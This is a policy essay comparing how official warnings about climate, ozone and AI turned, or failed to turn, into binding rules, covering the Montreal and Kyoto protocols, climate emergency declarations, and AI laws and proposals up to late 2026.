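According to All Our Yesterdays' *November 8, 1989* (2024), a history blog, Thatcher's first speech moved discussion of the greenhouse effect in Britain to a much higher level, but she had committed the country to very little, even after a special one-day cabinet meeting in April 1989. That June the Green Party won 15% of the British vote in the European Parliament elections. Her speech may have helped make voting Green respectable, but Green parties were also gaining elsewhere in Europe.

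The most durable result of Thatcher's warnings was the Hadley Centre, which opened in 1990 and still supplies much of Britain's climate research. She secured the money for it on her return from New York, according to The Ecologist's *Thatcher told UN*. AISI came out of Rishi Sunak's 2023 speech in much the same way. At the Hadley Centre's opening, Thatcher also set a target of returning Britain's emissions to their 1990 level by 2005 if other countries did their part. Britain met it easily, mainly because newly privatised electricity companies replaced coal with cheaper gas, rather than because of her speeches.

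Margaret Thatcher later changed her mind. In her book *Statecraft* (2002), she complained of climate alarmism, called the 1997 Kyoto Protocol an anti-growth and anti-American project, and wrote that plans to change the climate were an excuse for worldwide socialism. Her early warnings did not commit her to anything, and her critics could do little more than quote them.

Margaret Thatcher's party supported action on climate change for longer than she did. In 2008 the House of Commons passed the Climate Change Act by 463 votes to 3, with Conservative support. The consensus eventually broke, and in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act.

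American politicians divided much earlier. In August 1988, before Thatcher's first speech, George H. W. Bush promised during his presidential campaign to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In the late 1990s, just under half of both Republicans and Democrats told Gallup pollsters that global warming had already begun to have effects. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so but only about two-fifths of Republicans, which is consistent with voters following their party's leaders. Early warnings from conservative leaders in both countries did not prevent conservatives from later turning against climate policy.

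### From Rio to Paris

As president, Bush agreed to attend the 1992 summit in Rio de Janeiro only after negotiators had removed binding targets from the climate convention. The final text set industrialised countries a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by the end of the decade. The US Senate approved the convention within months.

Negotiators added binding targets at Kyoto in December 1997. Industrialised countries promised to cut their emissions by an average of about 5% from 1990 levels by 2008–12, while developing countries, including China, had no targets. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 that July against any agreement of this kind. President Bill Clinton's administration signed the protocol but never asked the Senate to approve it, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. The protocol came into force in February 2005, after Russia joined, but without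 the United States, then the largest emitter.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, the penalty for missing a target was having to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30%. Canada, which was far above its target, withdrew from the protocol in 2012. A penalty does little to enforce a rule if a government can avoid it by leaving the agreement with few consequences.

The Paris Agreement of December 2015 included almost every country by requiring less of them. Each government must submit a plan and report on its progress, but it chooses its own target and has no legal duty to meet it. *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice* (Zaelke, 2026) records that the United States left the agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026.

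A binding limit on emissions came into force a little over sixteen years after Thatcher's first speech. It excluded the two largest emitters, and governments then replaced it with targets they set themselves.

### Why ozone went faster

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden banned most CFC sprays within a few years. These countries, with Finland and Switzerland, later pressed for international controls. Britain, home to the large CFC producer ICI, was among the European countries that resisted them.

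In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but not to cutting CFCs. Two months later, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that much of the ozone above Antarctica was disappearing each spring. A shock like this can open a policy window, but governments had already signed the convention and agreed to resume talks on a protocol. In September 1987 negotiators in Montreal agreed to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists confirmed only afterwards that CFCs had caused the Antarctic ozone loss.

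Countries agreed to a binding ozone treaty without a famous warning speech from any president or prime minister beforehand. Thatcher gave her Royal Society speech a year after the treaty, and Ronald Reagan left the subject mostly to his officials, one of whom reportedly suggested that Americans wear hats and sunglasses as an alternative to controls. The pressure for a treaty came from scientists, campaigners, the UN Environment Programme, middle-ranking officials and the US Senate, which voted 80 to 2 for strong controls.

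*Environmental cooperation* (Sandler, 2017) contrasts the success of the Montreal Protocol with the failure of the Kyoto Protocol, though both dealt with global public goods, which benefit every country whether or not it pays for them. Much of the difference comes from what each treaty required governments to give up.

CFCs had possible replacements. DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs but earned only about 2% of its revenue from them, said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. That autumn an alliance of American producers and users, which had fought regulation for years, accepted international limits. Its members already faced rules at home and didn't want foreign competitors to escape them, and the companies best at developing new chemicals could expect to profit from the change. Fossil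 fuels supplied most of the world's energy, and oil companies had no comparable substitute to sell.

Cass Sunstein compared the two treaties in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), using estimates of what each would mean for the United States alone.

| | Cost to the US | Benefit to the US |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | $21 billion | About $3.6 trillion |
| Cutting CFCs with no other country doing so | $21 billion | About $1.4 trillion |
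| Kyoto Protocol | $325 billion | $12 billion |

The estimated benefits of the Montreal Protocol were mostly avoided skin cancer deaths over more than a century, so they depend heavily on how one values future lives. But they exceeded the costs by so much that the United States had good reason to cut CFCs even if no other country joined it. Its officials therefore never had to solve the problem of trust that ruined the nuclear talks of 1946.

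Trade measures gave countries with less to gain a reason to join. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Suppose a country earns 10 a year from selling refrigerators abroad and would pay 4 to switch to other chemicals. It stays outside if members make up 20% of its market, because it loses only 2, but joins if they make up 80%, because it would otherwise lose 8. Its joining then makes the next country more likely to join. Poorer countries also had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid their extra costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every UN member had joined.

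The Montreal Protocol has phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*. There has been some cheating, but scientists can detect CFCs from a distance, as the superpowers could detect nuclear tests in the atmosphere. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. A year later, other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

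A handful of companies make the most advanced AI models and the chips they run on, just as a handful made the chemicals that deplete ozone. But the AI companies earn most or all of their revenue from AI, and nobody has a safe substitute for superintelligence that could earn them as much. The countries now proposing to restrict access to their AI markets would be copying the Montreal Protocol's trade measures without the support of the world's largest AI producer.

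### A convention first, protocols later

Thatcher recommended that climate negotiations follow the model of the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol. Governments first agree a framework convention, which describes the problem, sets general aims and creates a secretariat and regular meetings. They then negotiate protocols with specific duties. Each protocol is a separate treaty, so a government can join the convention but refuse a protocol. Members can later tighten the rules. Under Montreal, they can speed up cuts in chemicals already listed by a two-thirds vote, which binds even those who voted against, but adding a new chemical requires a new round of ratification. Members used both procedures, and in 1990 they replaced the planned halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out.

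| | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Framework convention agreed | 1985 | 1992 |
| Protocol with binding targets agreed | 1987 | 1997 |
| Protocol in force | 1989 | 2005 |
| United States joined the protocol | Yes | No |
| Developing countries had targets | Yes, after a delay | No |
| Members restricted trade with non-members | Yes | No |

A general convention lets governments start while they still disagree about the science or the cost. Officials keep meeting and get to know one another, and they have a text to build on when a shock comes. The convention also requires so little that even reluctant governments can sign it. But a government that has signed can then claim to be acting while it blocks everything specific, as the United States did on the climate.

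The World Health Organization used the same method for tobacco. Governments adopted its framework convention in 2003 and, in 2012, a protocol on smuggling that came into force in 2018. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* argues that negotiating such treaties gives their standards credibility and helps governments defend their laws in court, as Uruguay did against a tobacco company. It also warns that talks are expensive, bring benefits only much later, and may fail or produce a treaty that doesn't work.

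The method suits a danger that grows over decades. If AISI is right that recursive self-improvement has come much closer, even the two and a half years between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol might be too long for AI.

### The climate emergency of 2019

On 1 May 2019 the House of Commons declared a climate emergency, and within two months the law required Britain to cut its net greenhouse gas emissions to zero by 2050. The previous target, set by the Climate Change Act, was a cut of 80%. From the timing alone, this official warning appears to have led to a binding rule, but the longer sequence of events suggests that the declaration had less influence.

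| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2016 | The energy minister tells MPs that the question is how, not whether, to put net zero into law |
| 8 October 2018 | The IPCC publishes its report on 1.5°C of warming |
| 15 October 2018 | Ministers ask their official advisers, the Climate Change Committee, about a net-zero date |
| April 2019 | Extinction Rebellion protesters block roads in central London |
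| 1 May 2019 | The Commons declares a climate emergency |
| 2 May 2019 | The committee recommends net zero by 2050 |
| 12 June 2019 | The government puts the change before Parliament |
| 27 June 2019 | The new target becomes law |

The declaration cannot have caused the request for advice, which came more than six months earlier, or the advice itself, which the committee had already finished writing. The declaration was an opposition motion that the Commons accepted without a vote, and it imposed no legal duty on the government.

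The declaration might still have affected how fast ministers acted. They turned this advice into law in eight weeks, but took between six and eight months to do the same with three of the committee's recommendations for five-year limits on emissions, made in 2010, 2015 and 2020. Something seems to have hurried them in 2019, perhaps the declaration, the protests, or the prime minister, Theresa May, who announced her resignation on 24 May and wanted an achievement to leave behind. She could change the target by a short order under the 2008 Act, without a new bill. The declaration may have brought the law forward by a few months, but ministers would almost certainly have adopted a similar target without it.

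### What places did after declaring an emergency

Local councils offer a better test, because many declared a climate emergency and some did not. The first British motion was in Bristol in autumn 2018, according to LSE's *We've declared a climate emergency*, and more than three-quarters of councils followed.

Howarth, Lane and Fankhauser (2021), in *What next for local government climate emergency declarations?*, interviewed sixteen academics, policymakers and campaigners about the declarations in London. Some boroughs had declared an emergency under pressure from residents, and others had followed the city's government or their neighbours. The interviewees saw the declarations as part statement of intent, part political gesture and part way to stimulate local action. The paper also cites an earlier study in which councils that declared an emergency tended to have more ambitious climate plans.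 But councils that already cared about the climate were more likely both to declare an emergency and to plan ambitiously, so it is hard to tell whether the declarations made a difference. The same difficulty arises in the Australian state of Victoria, where 39 of 79 councils had declared an emergency by the end of 2022. All but one of the 39 belonged to regional climate alliances, according to Climate Emergency Declaration's *Beyond the words*.

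Many councils did little after declaring a climate emergency. A review of 376 British authorities, reported in Local Government Lawyer's *Environmental law charity calls on councils to match action with rhetoric*, found that about 79% had declared an emergency but many needed to take their targets much more seriously in everyday decisions. The review also criticised the lack of central government funding. *Party politics and the effectiveness of local climate change policy frameworks* (2023) reports that when campaigners graded English councils' climate plans in 2021, the average score was below 50% and many councils had no plan. Councils with more Green members scored higher, which suggests that a council's political makeup matters after a declaration as well as before it.

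Carbon Copy's *Where Ambition Leads To More Action* reports that between 2017 and 2019 emissions fell by 9.3% in areas aiming for net zero by 2030, compared with 5.9% in areas aiming for 2050. The dates make it unlikely that the targets caused the difference, and Carbon Copy does not claim that they did. Most councils declared a climate emergency in 2019, so most of the reduction came before the declarations. Places that were already cutting emissions faster probably found it easier to promise more.

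*Does declaring a climate emergency impact consumer behavior?* (Maennig and Rohde, 2025) deals with this problem better. It uses a difference-in-differences method, comparing how electric cars' market share changed between 2015 and 2023 in German districts that had declared an emergency and in those that hadn't. This allows for some districts being greener from the start, provided the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends. The study found no significant effect. Car purchases depend far more on prices and national subsidies than on district councils, so the declarations may still have changed things that councils control, such as buses and building repairs.

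It is harder to tell whether declarations changed budgets, because councils seldom list climate spending separately. National governments provide the clearest examples of a declaration without a change of policy. Canada declared a climate emergency in June 2019 and backed the expansion of an oil pipeline the next day (*Mapping the movement for climate change and health in England*).

### Whether binding treaties change anything

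For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues searched 24,096 records for studies that measured a treaty's effects quantitatively. They found 224, of which 82 were good and detailed enough to combine statistically. Those 82 studies gave 199 estimates for 53 treaties on trade and finance, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security.

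Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. On average, the others had no measurable effect, and a few were associated with harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with increases in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* suggests this may be because repressive governments gained prestige by joining and faced few consequences for ignoring it. A trade agreement was associated with a fall in child labour, one of the largest improvements in the social outcomes studied.

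Hoffman and colleagues found that, for treaties outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms such as financial penalties or expulsion were the only design feature associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight bodies and transparency rules were not. According to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement, perhaps because their members profit from keeping them. Treaties negotiated among fewer countries also seemed to do better.

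This is discouraging for the AI texts of 2026, which rely mostly on testing, reporting and openness. The Montreal Protocol fits the pattern, since it dealt with an environmental problem by restricting trade.

The averages, though, show how clearly studies detected an effect better than they show how large it was. To combine studies of emissions, torture and exports, the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A treaty that cut a harm by 2%, with a standard error of 1%, scores 2, the same as one that cut a harm by 20%, with a standard error of 10%. Trade also produces unusually plentiful data, which can make effects easier to detect. An average near zero can hide a few treaties that worked very well. And governments may have added enforcement mostly where they already meant to comply.

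Treaties' effects were largest in studies that measured them from signature, much smaller in those that measured from ratification, and absent in those that measured from the date the treaty became binding, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Hoffman and colleagues infer that treaties work mainly through the attention and social pressure of negotiation, rather than through legal force. If so, officials' public commitments might do some good even if they never become law.

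But a government that has already begun closing its CFC factories has little reason not to sign a ban on CFCs. Researchers who measure emissions only from the date of signature would then attribute the later fall to the treaty, even though the closures began before it was signed.

The review also included only treaties among more than two countries, so its evidence does not cover an agreement between only the United States and China. Such an agreement might matter more for AI than any of the texts signed so far.

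## Whether binding rules on AI have followed the warnings

Governments have agreed one treaty on AI, and it does not deal with catastrophe. The EU, South Korea and some American states have passed the few laws that do. Britain has probably warned about AI more than any other country, but it has no law on frontier models.

### Britain's promise of a law

Three weeks after the Bletchley summit, Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced a bill to create an AI regulator. The House of Lords gave it a third reading on 10 May 2024, where peers heard that "it is time to legislate" (Parallel Parliament, *Third Reading*, 2024). Rishi Sunak called a general election that month and the bill fell. Holmes reintroduced it in March 2025, but UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2025) lists nothing after the first reading. The bill was mainly about coordinating the regulation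 of everyday AI, so passing it would have done little about loss of control.

Labour's 2024 manifesto, published seven months after Bletchley, promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won, and the King's Speech that July repeated the intention in vaguer words. In December 2025, the Labour MP Alex Sobel quoted the promise in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* and complained that his government had still not introduced a bill because of "competing priorities". Hansen, in *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*, says ministers abandoned the pledge for a weaker "Regulating for Growth" Bill. He was writing for a left-wing magazine that wants tighter control of American technology companies, but no AI bill has appeared since.

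The manifesto is some evidence that the warnings of 2023 changed what a British party could safely propose. A party expecting to govern promised binding rules on frontier AI and does not seem to have lost votes by doing so. But it then had a large majority for more than two years and did not keep the promise, so limits on what it could safely propose were probably not the obstacle.

On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced a bill of his own that ControlAI had drafted. Its first purpose, according to ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, is to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence in the United Kingdom. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence, which covers any AI system that could seriously damage British security because it can displace or get round the human authorities responsible. This definition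 doesn't require measuring intelligence, but a developer might not know that a model met it until the model had done the damage. The bill therefore also lets the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and systems that could lead to superintelligence.

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and seek a global agreement through the G20. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, took the letter as a sign of how quickly things can move once governments understand the risk. But lawmakers signed the letter, not ministers, and ControlAI had spent nearly two years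 recruiting such lawmakers. Sobel introduced the bill two weeks before Burnham told the United Nations that the world must heed warnings of existential risk, so his own warnings did not prompt it.

Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that backbenchers' bills rarely become law but often serve to pressure the government. Sobel's bill may have done so. On the day he introduced it, Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers were exploring narrower national security measures. Later that month, British officials told AI companies to expect legislation if they did not give the government full sight of new models, according to Hughes in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

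The narrower measure came on 19 October, when the government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's aim as learning how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thinks the amendment goes much further and would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. The powers would apply to a developer if, for example, a British energy company relied on its model. Ministers would still have to consult the industry and write detailed regulations before using the powers.

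If Parliament passes the amendment, Britain's first binding powers over frontier developers will come from a cybersecurity law. Burnham accepted that the bill does not fully address the wider problems of AI, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed giving the government the power to shut down a dangerous AI model. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* reports that the government rejected this, saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off".

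When asked on 30 November whether he would introduce a dedicated AI bill, Burnham said international principles should come first and gave no timetable. Ten days earlier, his government had responded to a parliamentary committee's call for comprehensive AI legislation by stressing the role of existing regulators. His new cabinet committee will coordinate ministers but has no power over AI companies.

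ControlAI wants national laws first and a treaty afterwards. Burnham wants the reverse, for a practical reason: a country without a leading AI company can lose access to the best models if it regulates alone. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Those figures suggest that countries lose little access by regulating alone, at least so far. The drawback of waiting is that Burnham is asking other governments to accept duties he has not yet placed on anyone at home.

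### How the EU came to regulate the most capable models

The EU's AI Act is the best case for testing whether warnings changed a law, because its successive drafts are public. Readers can compare the rules for powerful models in drafts from before and after Ursula von der Leyen read out the sentence on extinction in September 2023.

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated AI according to its use, with strict duties for uses such as hiring and policing, but had no rules for general-purpose models. Governments began adding such rules during 2022, because a model with many uses does not fit a law organised by use, and a small company that builds on such a model cannot inspect it. ChatGPT then made the need for these rules obvious. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to make developers of these models reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy.

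Negotiators agreed the final text of the EU's AI Act in December 2023, twelve weeks after von der Leyen's speech and five weeks after Bletchley. The Act created a separate top tier for models with "systemic risk", and it presumes a model belongs there if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The preamble mentions chemical and biological weapons, models that copy themselves, and failures to keep a model in line with human intentions.

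The official warnings can't explain why the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, since member governments and Parliament both wanted this before the warnings came. They could help explain the top tier, which negotiators worked out in autumn 2023, but so could the release of GPT-4 in March and Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October, which also used a threshold of computing power. The warnings may have made a strict tier easier to defend against France, Germany and Italy, which were resisting binding rules, though nobody has shown that they changed a vote.

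The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Companies can show that they are complying by following a code of practice, which Meta refused to sign. The code lists loss of control as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess.

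The EU AI Act mostly covers models that companies put on the European market and exempts much research and development before that point. This limit matters for recursive self-improvement, because a model that an American company used only to build its successor could largely escape the Act.

The EU has also loosened other parts of the law. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. Von der Leyen's Commission proposed the delay, and she signed the Finnish-Norwegian call two months after the amendments took effect. The delay leaves the rules on the most capable models in place, so the EU has been stricter about the dangers in the warnings than about everyday uses such as hiring.

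### American states and Washington

California passed the first American law on catastrophic AI risk. Scott Wiener, a state senator, outlined a bill in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit. It became SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a year later. Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener wrote a milder bill, SB 53, which drew on their report. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

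SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing these risks and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and must not punish employees who report a danger. They must also assess the risks of models they use only internally, which the EU's Act largely leaves out. This matters because several leading companies are based in California. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

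New York's legislature passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI.

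In Washington, some Republicans tried in 2025 to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. Donald Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026 he set up a voluntary process for companies to show the government their models before release, as ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports. His administration has ruled out requiring companies to get a licence first, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

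California and New York passed their AI laws after official warnings had faded from joint statements and while the national government was hostile to regulation. This counts against the view that legislators need a head of government to speak first. The warnings of 2023 could still have helped, since California's SB 1047 went through the legislature in the months after the Bletchley summit, and SB 53 grew out of SB 1047's failure. But the campaigners, researchers and legislators behind SB 1047 had started before the summit.

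### The rules compared

South Korea, which co-hosted the Seoul summit of May 2024, passed its AI Basic Act that December. The Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Legislators had been working on bills of this kind since 2020.

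China's rules are harder to connect to its warnings. Its regulation of generative AI requires security assessments for services offered to the public, mostly to control political content and protect personal data. Regulators published the regulation five days before Zhang Jun spoke of a "runaway wild horse" at the Security Council in July 2023. The Chinese document that describes AI seizing control from humans is a framework from a standards committee and carries no penalties.

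Negotiators began drafting the existing treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's convention, in 2022 and adopted it in May 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign that September. The convention requires governments to make sure their own use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but lets each government choose how to deal with private companies. It excludes national defence and most research, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. This had not happened a year after it opened for signature.

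Each delay in the table starts with the most recent earlier warning that the same government, or its national government, had joined. The delay ends on the date when negotiators settled the text or a governor signed it.

| Rule | Text settled | Nearest warning | Delay | Drafting began before that warning | Catastrophic risk | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | December 2023 | Bletchley | 5 weeks | Yes, in 2022 | Yes, within "systemic risk" | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
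| Council of Europe convention | May 2024 | Bletchley | 6 months | Yes, in 2022 | No | None |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | December 2024 | Seoul | 7 months | Yes, in 2020 | Partly | About $20,000 |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Seoul | 16 months | Yes, in an earlier bill of 2023–24 | Yes | $1 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Seoul | 19 months | No | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million |

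All five rules came after an official warning, but drafting of four had started before it. The delay between warning and rule mostly reflects how far drafting had got, as it did with nuclear treaties. The EU agreed on its rules for general-purpose models only five weeks after the Bletchley summit because governments had been working on them since 2022. New York's law is the only one in the table that legislators started after the nearest warning, and it took the longest.

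The rules differ more in their fines than in their delays. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million, or about eleven days' revenue. California's is $1 million, or less than half an hour's revenue. A fine that small would hardly deter a company that expected to gain from breaking the rule, though the company may also care about publicity or lawsuits after an accident. In the review of treaties discussed earlier, enforcement was the only feature associated with better results outside trade and finance. The convention has no enforcement, and of the five rules, only the EU's has a fine large enough to matter to a leading AI company.

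The warnings of late 2026 have not yet led to a new law, but this is little evidence that they won't, because the EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to signature. Britain's lack of a statute is harder to excuse as a matter of time. Three years have passed since the Bletchley summit, and for most of that period the government has been promising to legislate.

### Agreements that ask for less

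On 2 September 2026, at a meeting in North Carolina, G20 ministers endorsed the Carolina Principles, an American text on AI and other new technologies. Under the principles, governments should regulate AI sector by sector, avoid creating new regulatory bodies, and weigh what is lost when a useful product is delayed, according to Business Standard. The United States had arrived with this aim, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026), while Canada had signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation and public safety.

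Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said that every G20 nation, including China and Russia, had agreed. InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, also counts all 20 members. This may overstate the consensus, because the United States had been leaving South Africa out of G20 meetings. iDNES.cz's *Washington doporučil zemím G20 další cla. Zúčastnili se i Musk a Zuckerberg* reports that the United States did not invite South Africa to a meeting of finance ministers.

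Nineteen days later Australia, Canada, Germany, Türkiye and the European Commission signed the Finnish-Norwegian call, which asked UN members to explore a new international institution for AI. A diplomat could argue that the two texts are consistent, since exploring an institution is different from creating one. Some governments may also have changed their minds, because Jacob Coxon's resignation and the company heads' warnings came between the two texts. But neither text is binding, and a government that signs both has committed itself to very little. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, supported the American push for innovation, and in an interview after the meeting she called for close coordination against attacks by rogue AI models.

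The principles belong to a longer series of joint texts that require little of companies. The declaration from the February 2026 summit in New Delhi favoured "industry-led voluntary measures" on security. According to Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* (2026), 88 countries and international organisations backed it, more than backed any text that warned of catastrophe.

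On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on superintelligence at the White House. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on superintelligence. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump had earlier dismissed concern about AI safety as a "hoax", so his signature suggests that the events of that summer had made it politically risky for him to do nothing. Like the Seoul commitments of 2024, the accord could become the basis of a law, but it could also help companies argue that Congress doesn't need to pass one.

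The agreement between the United States and China may be the most important of these, though it has the least text. On 25 September the United States announced that it would set up a dialogue with China on superintelligence and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported. China confirmed the talks but called them simply a dialogue on AI. The arrangement resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963, which helped them communicate in a crisis but did not limit any weapon. The governments of the two countries that build most frontier models now have a place to negotiate, although neither has joined a warning about losing control of AI since the retreat of 2025.

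### A proposed ban in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a plan to ban superintelligence in early September and introduced the bill in the two houses of Congress on 23 and 24 September. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, nobody could train or modify an advanced AI system, which the bill generally defines as one trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. The EU uses almost the same threshold to decide which systems must be tested.

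Individuals who recklessly broke some of the rules in a proposed U.S. ban on superintelligence could go to prison for up to 20 years. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* compares this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. ExecutiveGov reports that companies could face what the bill calls a "corporate death penalty". It also reports that the bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop others from building superintelligence.

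Few people expected the bill to pass. Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, a Turkish report, noted that Republicans controlled Congress and the bill contradicted White House policy. But the proposal is evidence that the Overton window had shifted, at least on the left. In 2024 Greg Allen thought it would take a shock for the government to adopt Gladstone AI's proposed ban on very large training runs. Two and a half years later, after a shock, elected politicians proposed to halt such training, with prison terms for violators. They did so even though the American government had signed no joint warning since the Seoul statement of May 2024, under the previous president, and the current president was mocking the idea of guardrails.

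The midterm elections in November improved the prospects for some kind of law. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. If they all voted together, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster. They would need eleven Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House to override a Trump veto.

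Wiblin, who wants strong regulation, thinks a strict bill would struggle to reach those numbers. He thinks measures that both parties already like have a better chance, such as making companies protect their models from theft by China. Congress might also agree to protect whistleblowers, require companies to report incidents, or require them to be able to switch their systems off. Some Democrats want more. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor of the ban, has asked her party to put it and a pause on advanced AI at the top of its agenda from the first day.

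### Institutions and money

Official warnings have led to institutions more often than to laws. The clearest example is the International AI Safety Report, because governments commissioned it at the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. In a debate published by Westminster Brief, a peer told the House of Lords that the second edition appeared on 3 February 2026 with guidance from 100 experts from 30 countries.

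The UN's scientific panel on AI took longer to set up, and the idea came from more than one source. Von der Leyen proposed a global panel in her speech of September 2023, but António Guterres was already setting up an advisory body, which later also recommended one. Governments agreed to create the panel in September 2024, and the General Assembly established it, with 40 experts, in August 2025. Similarly, Margaret Thatcher called for a climate convention while UN officials were also preparing one.

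In Britain, the funding came before the warnings. In April 2023 the government put £100 million into a taskforce on powerful AI models, which became the AI Safety Institute after Sunak's speech that October. The 2026 Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, defending against cyberattacks and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, and the Prime Minister's Office described this money as already settled when it publicised Burnham's warning. The government was clearly taking AI seriously, but the warnings can't have caused funding that preceded them, though they may have made it harder to cut.

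Institutes and reports are also easier to agree on than laws, because they require little of governments and do not force companies to do anything. AISI still has no statutory power to test a model. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, proposed amendments to the cybersecurity bill on this subject. The government's own October amendment would give testing powers to ministers, who could presumably rely on AISI's staff to use them.

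### The reception of the Manchester Compact

Burnham's Manchester Compact would be the most direct route from an official warning to an international agreement. Britain hopes G20 leaders will agree to it in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. Officials have not decided whether it would be binding, and Enikos, citing Politico, reports that few people know what form it will take. Burnham and his staff were still working on its four principles over the weekend before he presented them to MPs.

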